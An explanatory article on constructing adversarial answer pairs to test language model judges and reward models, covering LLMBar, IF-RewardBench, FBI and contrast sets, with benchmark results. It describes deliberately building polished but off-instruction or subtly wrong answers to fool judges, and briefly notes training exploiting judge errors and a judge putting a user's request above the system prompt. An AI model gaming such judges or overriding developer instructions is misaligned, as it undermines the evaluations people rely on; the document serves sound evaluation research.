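# Constructing hard and adversarial test pairs for benchmarking language model judges

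## What a judge test pair is, and why randomly collected pairs test little

A language model judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers and reports which answer is better. Such judges came into wide use around 2023 because human readers are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, miss most of what makes a free-form answer good. Judges also make mistakes, so researchers test them by giving them pairs of answers for which the better one is already recorded and counting how often they pick it. A collection of such pairs is a judge benchmark, and its usefulness depends almost entirely on which pairs it contains.

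### What judges do

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a general scheme in which a judge receives the material to assess, a set of criteria and sometimes a reference answer. The judge returns a verdict and, if required, an explanation and suggestions for improvement. It can score one answer, compare two, or rank a list. Verdicts in one form cannot always be converted into another. A judge may give one answer five points and another four, yet choose the four-point answer when comparing them side by side. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

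A reward model is similar to a judge, but it only scores, giving each answer a separate number r. Its developers train it on human choices so that the predicted chance of people preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). Under this formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. Pairs can also test a reward model, which succeeds if it gives the better answer the higher score.

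Developers use judges to compare models, supply rewards in training and choose among candidate answers. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used judges in all three ways. Its simulated annotators, which were language models with varied prompts, compared each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model on 805 instructions. A thousand comparisons cost $12, against $300 for crowdworkers. The project also trained models against a reward model and used a reward model to pick the best of up to 1,024 candidate answers.

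The damage a judge's mistakes do depends on how the judge is used. When a developer compares two models over hundreds of prompts, random mistakes partly cancel out. Training amplifies mistakes, because it pushes a model towards whatever scores well, deserved or not. Dubois and colleagues found that as training raised the reward, human approval of their models first rose and then fell. Choosing among many candidates carries a similar risk, because one wrong answer that the judge scores too highly is enough to spoil the choice. A developer therefore needs to know how a judge behaves when the worse answer looks good, and average performance on ordinary answers is a poor guide to that.

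### What a test pair contains

A test pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a gold label that records which answer is better. For example, the prompt might be "Was 1900 a leap year? Answer in one sentence and give the rule." One answer is "No, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400." The other is "Yes, because 1900 is divisible by 4, and every year divisible by 4 is a leap year." The gold label marks the "No" answer as better. The worse answer is still fluent, keeps to one sentence and gives the rule that most people half remember.

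The usual score is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the better answer, so random guessing scores about 50%. Stricter benchmarks show each pair in both orders and count it as correct only if the judge is right both times. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) puts one right answer among three wrong ones, which lowers the score from guessing to 25% and leaves more room between a weak judge and a strong one.

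### Pairs with no better answer

The cheapest way to fill a benchmark is to collect prompts, draw two answers to each from ordinary chat models and pay people to say which they prefer. Dubois and colleagues drew both answers from one small model with seven billion parameters and hired 16 crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. A worker's choice matched the majority of three others 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the pairs differed only in punctuation. When workers had a preference, it often followed surface features of the text. They chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer containing a list 69% of the time.

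Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, report a figure that looks just as low. Their human readers, mostly graduate students, agreed with one another 63% of the time on the opening questions of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, cite both numbers against a chance level of 50% to argue against random pairs. That baseline is wrong for MT-Bench, because its readers could also declare a tie, which makes chance agreement 33%. Without the ties, they agreed 81% of the time against a chance level of 50%, so they agreed well when they saw a difference. But dropping the ties also cuts the number of votes from 721 to 479, which suggests that in about a third of the comparisons at least one reader saw no winner.

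Larger collections show the same thing. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes in two public datasets of ten to twelve thousand pairs each. Excluding pairs that every annotator rated as a tie or only slightly different, they found that annotators preferred opposite answers in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They then read a sample of these disputes and found that length was the most common cause, at around 40% of cases. In one pair, the prompt was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. Outright errors in an answer contributed to only 14% of the disputes in one dataset and 24% in the other. Most of the disagreement came from taste or vague prompts, and more annotators would not have settled it.

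People do not always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time, though the sample is small. They repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% of those marked "slightly better". *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between human annotators on 300 pairs, each with answers from two different models. Answers from two models probably differ more than two draws from one small model, which would explain some of the gap with AlpacaFarm. Human agreement evidently depends heavily on how much the two answers differ.

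Suppose 40% of a benchmark's pairs have no better answer and are in effect labeled at random. A judge that is right on 90% of the remaining pairs scores 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74%, and a judge that is right on 80% scores 68%. The ten-point difference in accuracy shrinks to six, and even a perfect judge scores only 80%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling for several older preference datasets even lower, between 60% and 70%.

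Unlike coin tosses, real labels follow tastes that a judge may happen to share, which makes matters worse. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, ran 21 judges on 50,013 pairs from 17 public sources and had each judge compare the answers overall and on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and correctness. They then kept the attribute verdicts fixed and fitted only their weights in the final choice to each source's labels. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and the gain was still four points after excluding one source with marked style differences. A judge can therefore gain several points on such data without detecting anything new about the answers. The tastes also vary between sources, with longer answers tending to win in one and lose in another.

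One of their examples is a pair of home-workout plans on which 19 judges split 8 to 11. All 19 rated plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated plan A more insightful. No gold label would be justified for this pair. The same is true of "red" and "green" as replies to "Name a color of the rainbow", a case that Malik and colleagues use to check that a reward model does not favour one right answer over another. Yet some of the disputes among the judges were about facts. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64% of the time, compared with 86% for attributes in general. Factual disputes often have a right answer, so they can be used to build a useful test.

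### Pairs that anyone can judge

Random collection also produces pairs in which the better answer is obvious. When a strong model is paired with a weak one, its answer is usually more correct, but also longer, better organised and more fluent, so a judge can pick the better answer on style alone. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with human readers rose from 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for models far apart in strength. A judge's average score on a benchmark therefore depends on which models the builder paired.

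Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) add in *JudgeBench* that judges may favour their own model's text, so a pair with answers from two different models can raise or lower a judge's score for reasons unrelated to the answers' quality.

Both weaknesses are visible in the results of Lambert and colleagues. Their Chat section includes pairs such as GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. Their Prior Sets section reuses older human preference data. Chat Hard consists mostly of pairs that Zeng and colleagues built or selected so that one answer follows the instruction and the other does not, along with some pairs of answers with similar ratings. Six of the reward models they tested score as follows, in percent:

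| Reward model | Chat | Prior Sets | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| pair-preference-model-LLaMA3-8B | 98.3 | 74.6 | 65.8 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 99.4 | 74.9 | 65.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 96.9 | 75.3 | 58.1 |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 98.3 | 75.1 | 57.9 |
| reward-model-Mistral-7B-instruct | 97.8 | 74.3 | 50.7 |

These models are long out of date, but the pattern has more to do with the tests than with the models. The six models' scores in the first two columns are too similar to choose among them. In the third, one model gets three in four pairs right and another does no better than chance. Zeng and colleagues found much the same with prompted judges, which scored similarly on three earlier benchmarks, including MT-Bench, but differed clearly on the benchmark Zeng's team built.

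A judge can score well on random pairs and still make basic errors. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with Zheng and colleagues' human readers 85% of the time, more often than the readers agreed with each other. The researchers also gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. At least one of these errors was on an elementary problem that GPT-4 could solve when shown only the question.

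Random pairs are still useful for predicting which chatbot people will like, because they measure how well a judge agrees with people on the sort of answers people see. Zheng and colleagues set out to measure this agreement. But random pairs are a poor way to find out whether a judge notices that an answer is wrong.

### Deciding what "better" means

A gold label that rests on more than taste needs a rule for which answer is better. Tan and colleagues propose ranking answers first by whether they follow the instruction, then by factual and logical correctness, and last by style, using each criterion only to break ties on the ones before it. Their example is the question "What is the capital of Spain?" The reply "1+1=2" is true but should lose to "Barcelona", which is false but attempts the question, and "Madrid" would beat both.

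The order is useful for building pairs with defensible labels. To test for correctness, a builder makes sure that both answers follow the instruction, then makes the wrong one's style as attractive as possible. The order works less well as a universal rule. The leap-year prompt requires one sentence, so a correct answer in two sentences breaks the instruction, while the false answer "Yes, because 1900 is divisible by 4" follows it. Applied strictly, the order ranks the false answer higher, which few people asking about 1900 would want. The Spanish example avoids this difficulty because "1+1=2" does not follow the instruction at all.

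Careful builders avoid such conflicts rather than decide which quality should win. For instance, Malik and colleagues test whether judges notice a broken constraint such as "Answer without the letter u", and they checked by hand that the answer obeying the constraint had not become worse in other ways. Judges also rank these qualities differently. Cao and colleagues found one that gave more weight to instruction-following than to correctness, and another that gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. If a pair sets two of these qualities against each other, a judge's failure may reflect different priorities rather than a lack of skill.

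### Where the gold label comes from

In labelling by construction, the builder of a test pair knows the label because they created the difference between the answers. *BabelJudge* (2026) takes a high-quality answer, runs it through a function that damages it in a controlled way, and records the original as better. For example, one could replace 400 with 800 in the leap-year answer. The "No" would still be right, but the rule would wrongly exclude 2000, which was a leap year. Such labels take little effort to produce and don't require anyone to read the answers. They are correct only if the change makes the answer strictly worse, which is easy to get wrong. Replacing "only if" with "if" breaks the logic because the sentence no longer rules out 1900, but most readers would take the two versions to mean the same thing.

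For their factual pairs, Malik and colleagues instructed models to put subtle errors into some answers. They then had two language models check every answer independently, and kept a label only where the two agreed.

In verification, the builder lets models answer freely, then finds out which answers are right using an answer key, unit tests for code, or a small program that checks a constraint. The labels therefore don't depend on anyone's taste. Tan and colleagues did this with exam, puzzle, mathematics and programming questions, pairing answers that passed with answers that failed.

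But automatic checks are literal. Tan and colleagues found correct solutions that had failed only because of their formatting, so they had a second language model read each answer and dropped any that the model and the checker judged differently. Malik and colleagues checked all their mathematics items by hand for a similar reason. An answer key can also be too lenient, because it normally covers only the final result. "No, because 1900 is not divisible by 4" would pass a check for the word "No", although 1900 is divisible by 4. Most of what people ask chatbots has no answer key.

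That leaves expert reading, where informed people study both answers and decide which is better. It can cover any prompt and any kind of fault. Zeng and colleagues themselves examined all 419 pairs in their benchmark, LLMBar, and discarded or rewrote those without an objectively better answer. Two team members who had not curated the pairs then labelled a sample of 80 and agreed on 94%. Comparing this with the figures for random pairs shows how much of the usual disagreement comes from the choice of pairs. But the readers were colleagues with a shared idea of the task, and outsiders might have agreed less.

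Expert reading is slow, which keeps such sets small, and it becomes less reliable as questions get harder. Tan and colleagues argue that people under time pressure favor answers that sound plausible or run longer, the same habits that a hard pair is supposed to expose in a judge. Considered opinions are not always firm either. When Zheng and colleagues showed their readers a GPT-4 verdict that contradicted their own, the readers were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases.

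Each kind of label can be wrong in its own way, so builders often combine them, constructing or verifying a label and then having someone read the pair. They start with the worse answer, which must be tempting but wrong for a reason that can be stated. They can write a polished answer to a slightly different request, plant an error in a good answer, or collect errors that models make unprompted. They then remove differences such as length and formatting, which would let a judge guess the better answer. Next, they select the difficult pairs, usually by running judges on the candidates, which creates a problem because language models are then helping to choose the test for language models. Selecting for difficulty also picks up pairs with wrong labels, since a judge that disagrees with a wrong label appears to have failed, so builders need to check the labels again. Finally, they test the finished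 set, and they replace it when it becomes too easy for judges.

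## Writing polished answers that miss the instruction

A judge may prefer a well-written answer even when it does not do what the prompt asked. To test for this, a benchmark builder chooses a prompt with a requirement that any reader can check, then writes a plain answer that meets the requirement and a more polished one that does not.

The leap-year prompt already has such a requirement, "Answer in one sentence". The better answer is still the single correct sentence beginning with "No". The new worse answer is a short, accurate essay with a title, a bold "No", three bullet points setting out the rule, and a final paragraph on the calendar reform of 1582, which dropped three leap days in every 400 years. Someone who compares the two answers without rereading the prompt will probably prefer the essay, but a judge that prefers it has missed the one-sentence requirement.

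An answer can stray much further from the instruction than this. Suppose the essay explained leap years in general but never addressed 1900. It would look just as thorough but wouldn't answer the question. Many people would defend the first essay and hardly anyone would defend the second, which matters when interpreting a judge's mistake.

### LLMBar's four methods

LLMBar, Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, contains 319 adversarial pairs of this kind. The team took prompts from the public collections Alpaca, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT, and produced the worse answers in four ways. They then kept the candidates that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got wrong, and checked those by hand.

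The largest subset, Neighbor (134 pairs), uses an answer to a similar but different prompt. For each prompt I in a collection D, the method looks up a neighbour I′:

I′ = argmax sim(I, I″), over all I″ in D with sim(I, I″) < ε

Here sim is the cosine similarity between two prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning in a model. The formula picks the most similar prompt whose similarity is below the threshold ε. Suppose the collection holds "Is 1900 a leap year?" with a similarity of 0.97, "Was 2000 a leap year?" with 0.90 and "When did the First World War begin?" with 0.30. With a threshold of 0.95, the method chooses the question about 2000. Without the threshold, it would choose the first question, whose answer is also right for the original prompt. A prompt picked at random would more likely resemble the third, and any judge would reject an answer about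 the war.

A weak model, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, answers the original prompt. The answer to the neighbouring prompt comes from the collection itself, where a stronger writer produced it: the OpenAI model text-davinci-003 in Alpaca, ChatGPT in ShareGPT and people in OpenAssistant. The answer that the gold label marks as worse is therefore the more polished one, which leads a judge that favours good writing to choose it. Such a judge would have no reason to favour either answer if one strong model had written both.

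The drawback is that the weak model often answers incorrectly. One prompt asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. LLaMA-7B answered 144, which the team corrected to 96. The worse answer was written for a different question, "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?", and gives the formula 6s² without applying it. It also says to multiply the side "by itself twice", which doesn't match the formula, so a judge could reject the answer for that error without noticing that it addresses the wrong question.

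For GPTInst (92 pairs), GPT-4 writes the neighbouring prompt and ChatGPT answers it. The team asked GPT-4 for a prompt whose correct answer would look as much as possible like a correct answer to the original without being one. ChatGPT failed to write such prompts almost every time. GPT-4 succeeded, mostly by swapping one phrase for a related one, such as changing "twice as old as my sister" to "half as old as my brother". The results are less varied than Neighbor's, and some swaps barely change the question. In one published example, a question about why people feel remorse over immoral actions became one about why they feel guilt over unethical behaviour. A good answer to either question would also answer the other, so someone has to read each pair.

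For GPTOut (47 pairs), the team asked GPT-4 directly for an answer that looked right but did not help. GPT-4 usually gave either a correct answer or one too bad to fool anyone. For example, when asked why 4/16 equals 1/4, it replied that the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction. The task is hard because most of what makes an answer look right to a careful reader also makes it right. Even the pairs that were kept can be debatable. One prompt asks for a sentence reflecting the order of the numbers 1 to 8, and the supposedly worse answer states that they run from smallest to largest.

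The team wrote the remaining 46 pairs, called Manual, themselves. One prompt asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The better answer says there was an independence referendum. The worse one says that on that date Catalonia was in north-eastern Spain, then describes its culture, economy and politics without mentioning the vote.

### The 2023 results

GPT-4 with a plain prompt chose the better answer in 73.1% of its verdicts on the adversarial pairs, compared with 93.5% on LLMBar's 100 natural pairs, which the team selected and edited from older preference data. The best prompt raised the adversarial score to 82.8%. It added written rules, a few questions about the specific prompt that GPT-4 had first composed, and GPT-4's own answer as a reference. The table gives averaged accuracy in percent, along with the scores of two reward models:

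| | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4, rules only | 78.7 | 86.4 | 77.7 | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4, rules, questions and reference | 85.4 | 89.7 | 72.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 |
| Reward model trained on human labels | 38.1 | 30.4 | 51.1 | 32.6 | 38.0 |
| Reward model trained on model labels | 17.9 | 20.7 | 59.6 | 26.1 | 31.1 |

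The average gives the four subsets equal weight despite their different sizes. When weighted by the number of pairs, GPT-4 scores about 71% with the plain prompt and 84% with the best one. Most of the improvement came on Neighbor and GPTInst. The drop on GPTOut amounts to only four of 94 verdicts, since that subset has 47 pairs, each judged in two orders.

The last reward model strongly preferred the polished answer and was right on 24 of the 134 Neighbor pairs, where guessing would have given about 67. Reversing its choices would give 82.1% accuracy on Neighbor, well above GPT-4 with the plain prompt. A judge can therefore do well on this subset just by favoring plainer answers, so a high score there is convincing only if the judge also does well on pairs where the polished answer is better.

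Expert readers agreed with each other on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs, or 95%. With so few pairs, the true rate could be between about 86% and 99%. This figure measures agreement between two people, while GPT-4's scores measure agreement with the gold label, so they are not quite comparable. If both readers were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, 95% agreement would mean each was right about 97% of the time.

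With the same rules in the prompt, asking GPT-4 to reason before giving its verdict lowered its score from 80.8% to 76.6%. The team found that GPT-4 often favoured the better-looking answer even more strongly in its written reasoning. This may be because a judge that starts by listing each answer's merits finds more to list in an essay than in a single sentence.

### Two answers from one model

Pairing a weak writer with a strong one leaves a large difference in style between the answers. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this in FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs whose prompts each contain one to five constraints, such as a limit of 20 words on a summary. Both answers in a pair come from the same small model, but only one meets all the constraints. This keeps their style similar, so a judge has to check the constraints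 to find the better answer. A program can count words, but some constraints concern style or a described situation and need a reader.

The set was hard for the judges of January 2025. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct picked the better answer in both orders for 52.2% of pairs, where guessing separately in each order would give 25%. A judge that Saha and colleagues trained to write a checking plan and then carry it out reached 65.4%. That judge scored 72.3% on prompts with one constraint and 57.6% on prompts with five. There are only about 40 pairs for each number of constraints, but all six judges in the comparison did worse with five constraints than with one.

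*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to 842 prompts, again taking all the answers to a prompt from one model. People or scripts record whether each answer meets each constraint. One answer counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. Two answers that each break a different constraint never form a pair, so nobody has to decide which constraint matters more. Annotators then remove ambiguous pairs, including those in which the worse answer is better written, and 71.2% of the pairs remain. LLMBar was designed to include pairs with a better-written worse answer, to test whether a judge can resist polish. Because IF-RewardBench removes such pairs, it tests whether a judge can find the broken constraint when polish is no distraction.

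It takes less work to tell a model directly to violate the instruction. *SEQUOR* (2026) gave models 500 combinations of a task and a constraint, and told them to satisfy the constraint in one answer and violate it in the other. This labels the answers with almost no extra work, although *SEQUOR* inspected only a subset by hand. A model told to break a rule may also break it blatantly, as GPT-4 often did in GPTOut.

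Other recent benchmarks, including *RubricEval* (2026), drop the pair and ask about each requirement separately. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) has judges mark 653 constraints as met, partly met or not met. One prompt asks for two sentences without the letter "e", and the answer ends with "A fox hops near a lone tree", a violation that is easy to miss. The accuracy scores need careful interpretation because a judge that marked every constraint as met would score 85.0%, and eight of the eleven judge configurations tested scored lower than that. The judges also tended to accept partly met constraints as met. A pair can hide this weakness, since a judge may choose the right answer without knowing which constraint the other one broke.

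### Scores since 2023

By early 2026 many judges had caught up with or passed the best GPT-4 result on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. Wen and colleagues compared judges on several benchmarks, including IFBench, a 2025 set of 444 pairs that GPT-4o helped to produce. The last column measures how well a judge ranks several answers to the same prompt, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is what guessing gives:

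| Judge | LLMBar adversarial, % | IFBench, % | IF-RewardBench, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 88.7 | 80.2 | 0.513 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.1 | 67.8 | 0.288 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1 | 62.8 | 0.133 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.3 | 75.7 | 0.456 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 83.1 | 62.4 | 0.054 |

LLMBar can no longer separate the first three judges, which are within a point of each other on it but 17 points apart on IFBench. Wrong labels may explain some of the low IFBench scores, because its builders relied on GPT-4o. But IF-RewardBench, whose labels people checked, ranks the five judges in the same order as IFBench.

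*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) tested newer judges on all 419 LLMBar pairs, including the easier natural ones. With reasoning on, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 89.6%. GPT-5.6 scored 87.8% without reasoning, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, scored 74.2%. Weighting the 2023 results in the same way gives GPT-4 about 87% with its best prompt. Three years of better models have therefore added only about four points, largely because GPT-4 was already close to the expert readers' 94% agreement.

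The adversarial pairs are still difficult for small judges. *VERA* (2026), which presents a method for periodically updating a judge, reports a rise from 60% to 65% for a judge with 8 billion parameters and from 57% to 70% for one with 14 billion.

The finding that reasoning does not help judges has not held up. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In Subramanian's tests, reasoning raised GPT-5.6's score by about two points and that of the small model Qwen3.5-4B from 67.3% to 84.7%, although the 84.7% comes from showing the answers in only one order. The results probably changed because recent models learn to reason at length during training, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 was prompted to write a brief explanation.

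### When the broken constraint is trivial

One objection is that a judge may have good reason to prefer the leap-year essay. The essay is correct, explains more than the single sentence does, and takes half a minute to read. The person who wrote "in one sentence" may only have meant "keep it short" and may be glad of the history. The judge may have noticed the constraint and decided that it was unimportant. If so, marking the judge wrong measures its obedience much more than its reading ability.

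There is evidence that judges differ in this way. Cao and colleagues found that two judges chose different winners in 14.5% of cases where they agreed on every quality both had assessed consistently, with at least 20 such qualities per case. The weight each judge gave to each quality was also stable between the two halves of the data, so the disagreements are not just noise. GPT-4's results on LLMBar are consistent with this. Adding three written rules to the prompt raised its score by almost eight points. Some of its earlier mistakes may have occurred because the prompt left unclear what the team meant by "better", though the rules may also have made it read the prompts more carefully.

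A few LLMBar pairs are open to the objection. One prompt asks what the phrase "smaller fish to fry" means. The answer labelled better makes up a meaning for those words. The answer labelled worse explains "bigger fish to fry", the idiom most people typing that prompt would be trying to remember, so they would learn more from it. In another pair, the prompt is "Make up a nickname for me." The answer labelled better asks for an interesting fact about the user, and the one labelled worse offers "Nickname". That nickname is useless, but it is an attempt at the task, while the other answer contains no nickname.

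For most off-instruction answers, however, the objection fails. Neighbor answers usually respond to a different question, and an explanation of where Catalonia is doesn't help someone who asked about the events of October 1, 2017. Small constraints can also matter for reasons that a judge cannot see. Saha and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for a pub's name and type in a fixed format, and an answer that adds the pub's location and price range. A person might welcome the extra details, but a program that expects two fields might fail when it receives four. Taking explicit requests seriously is a sensible default for a judge, especially in training, where a model that is rewarded despite ignoring small constraints will learn to ignore them.

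In the remaining cases, like the leap-year essay, the worse answer is correct and useful, and the constraint has no stated purpose. Labeling that answer "worse" is fair only if the prompt or the judging rules make following the constraint a criterion.

### Saying which requirement comes first

The simplest remedy is to give the constraint a purpose. The leap-year prompt could add: "Your reply will go on a quiz card with room for one sentence." The essay would not fit on the card, so its failure is no longer trivial. The requirement should also be exact, such as "in one sentence" rather than "briefly", to avoid dispute over whether an answer meets it. The better answer must be correct and complete, so that the essay's only advantages are extras the user did not request.

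The judge's instructions can also determine which answer should win. In their first rule for GPT-4, Zeng and colleagues put carrying out the instruction ahead of helpfulness, accuracy and detail. Their second rule is that an answer should contain neither more nor less than the prompt asks for, which clearly rules out the essay. Subramanian instead puts correctness first, then every explicit instruction, then helpfulness.

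Both orders rank the single sentence above the essay, because both answers are correct. Only the first order would also rank the false "Yes" sentence above the essay. Judges that follow Subramanian's order may therefore lose points on LLMBar for following their instructions when a pair sets the two qualities against each other. A builder who keeps such pairs should give every judge the order used to label them.

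Ranking the criteria explicitly also works better than just listing them. Cao and colleagues point out that a judge given only a list still has to decide how much each item counts. Even strict wording can leave decisions to the judge. One rule in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) makes any material factual or instruction-following error grounds for rejecting an answer, but the judge must still decide whether a second sentence is a material error.

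Rules can also be too specific. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* includes a prompt written for the Neighbor subset that tells the judge to penalise answers that solve the neighbouring task. This warns the judge about the trap, so the score is a poor guide to how it would do without a warning. The prompt also tells the judge to choose answer A if it fits the task and B otherwise, so when both seem to fit, the verdict depends on the order of the answers.

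Stating which instruction takes priority matters most when two instructions conflict. Some prompts in IF-RewardBench include a system prompt, written by a developer and meant to outrank the user's requests. In one case, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks, while the user asks why Algiers is the best place for a vacation and wants at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The gold label favours the answer that obeys the system prompt. On prompts from the source that supplied most of these conflicts, 14 of 16 judges had negative rank correlations, as low as −0.57. Guessing would give a correlation near zero, so these judges were mostly putting the user's request first. In a similar case, Gemini-3-Flash noticed the conflict and chose the answer that obeyed the user because it seemed more useful. If a pair is meant to test whether a judge can spot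 a broken constraint, the judge's instructions should state that the system prompt takes priority. Otherwise, the pair tests whether the judge already ranks the system prompt above the user.

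## Planting one error in a good answer

Off-instruction answers test whether a judge takes the request into account. They are a poor test of whether it detects a false statement, because the two answers usually differ in length, tone and content, and any of these can decide the verdict. A minimal pair removes most of those differences by matching a good answer with a copy that has a single change making it worse. A judge that reliably picks the original has probably detected the change, since there is little else to distinguish the two answers.

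The builder starts with a correct answer, ideally one that somebody has checked in full, not only for its final result. They choose a type of error, such as a wrong number or a missing exception, and introduce it while changing as few words as possible. They then confirm that the edited answer is worse for the person who asked. Finally, they compare the two texts to check that nothing else changed, because a model told to insert one mistake may also shorten a sentence or drop a useful example.

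### One sentence damaged in four ways

The better answer to the leap-year prompt is "No, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400." Here are four ways to damage it:

| Error type | Edited answer | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | No, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 200. | The rule is false and would allow 1800 to be a leap year. |
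| Reversed logic | No, because a year divisible by 400 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 100. | The rule is true but does not apply to 1900. |
| Overclaim | No, because a year divisible by 100 is never a leap year. | The rule is false for 2000. |
| Omission | No, because 1900 is divisible by 100. | The exception for multiples of 400 is missing. |

All four are right about 1900, but they test a judge in different ways. To reject the invented rule, the judge must remember the real one or try a year like 1800. Trying 2000 wouldn't help, because it is divisible by both 200 and 400. The reversed sentence contains no false statement, since every year divisible by 400 is also divisible by 100, so the judge has to notice that the reason does not support the conclusion.

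The omission may not be an error. Most people would say 1900 was not a leap year because it is divisible by 100. The prompt says "give the rule", so a builder can argue that an answer without the exception is incomplete. If the prompt were "Was 1900 a leap year?", many readers would prefer the shorter answer. The gold label for an omission depends on the prompt far more than the label for a false number does, because whether something is missing depends on what the reader needed. The error types also overlap, since the overclaim in the table came from deleting the same exception.

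### Contrast sets and counterfactual edits

Minimal pairs are older than language model judges. In 2011, Hector Levesque proposed testing computers with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where replacing "big" with "small" changes what "it" refers to. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) cite that work in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* and extend the idea to ordinary test sets. They were concerned that models were passing tests by using accidental patterns. In SNLI, a dataset in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where the second sentence follows from the first. A model can exploit this without understanding either sentence.

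Their remedy is to surround a test item x with close variants whose correct labels the builder knows. A contrast set C(x) is a sample from

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where y′ is the correct label for the variant x′, d measures how far apart two items are, and ε is a small limit. Usually y′ differs from the label of x. In practice, the experts who had built each dataset decided for themselves what counted as close. For example, a caption about two dogs in a photograph becomes false if the dogs become cats or the two become three. A model passes only if it labels every item in the set correctly. This is a demanding standard: a model that is right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all of a set of four right only 41% of the time. The same standard would suit the leap-year sentence, where a judge could have to prefer the original to each of its damaged copies.

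Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, which took about a week of work per thousand items. Models scored up to 25% lower on these sets than on the original tests. The team did not use models in the editing, so that the sets would not reflect one model's weaknesses. They also point out that a contrast set can expose failures but can't rule them out, since a model that passes may still fail on a variant nobody wrote.

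Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had people revise one of the two sentences in SNLI examples until the correct label changed. A model trained on 500,000 original examples scored 90.4% on original test items, 74.3% when editors had revised the second sentence and 54.3% when they had revised the first. Another model, which saw only the second sentence, scored 69%, although the task should require both. Retraining it on original and revised examples together lowered its score to 44%, because the same sentence now appeared with different labels and its wording no longer indicated the label.

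Judge pairs share this property, but a model tested on a contrast set sees one version at a time, while a judge sees the original and the damaged copy together and can locate the change by comparing them. In ordinary use, two answers from different models share few phrases, so a judge has to find an error without a corrected copy beside it. Success on minimal pairs shows that a judge can weigh a difference that the comparison makes obvious, which is easier than finding the error unaided.

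Small edits may also be unrepresentative. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argue that small edits produce simplistic changes, and propose looser rewrites that read more naturally. In some settings, training on these rewrites improved sentiment classifiers more than training on hand-edited examples did. When testing a judge, however, a looser rewrite brings back the uncertainty about which difference the judge responded to.

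### FBI and its 22 kinds of damage

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduced FBI, a benchmark that tests judges on answers with targeted edits. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then damaged its own answers in 22 ways, including misspelling words, swapping names, using the wrong units and removing facts. Of the 2,400 edited answers, 1,884 contain an intended error. The other 516 are harmless rewrites, which a good judge should rate the same as the original.

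Seventeen graduate students checked the edits with a tool that highlighted the differences, and they accepted an error only if it warranted a lower score. These checks were needed because GPT-4-Turbo sometimes made a different kind of error from the one requested, or described the right error in its notes but left it out of the answer. The students corrected failed edits by hand and labelled others harmless.

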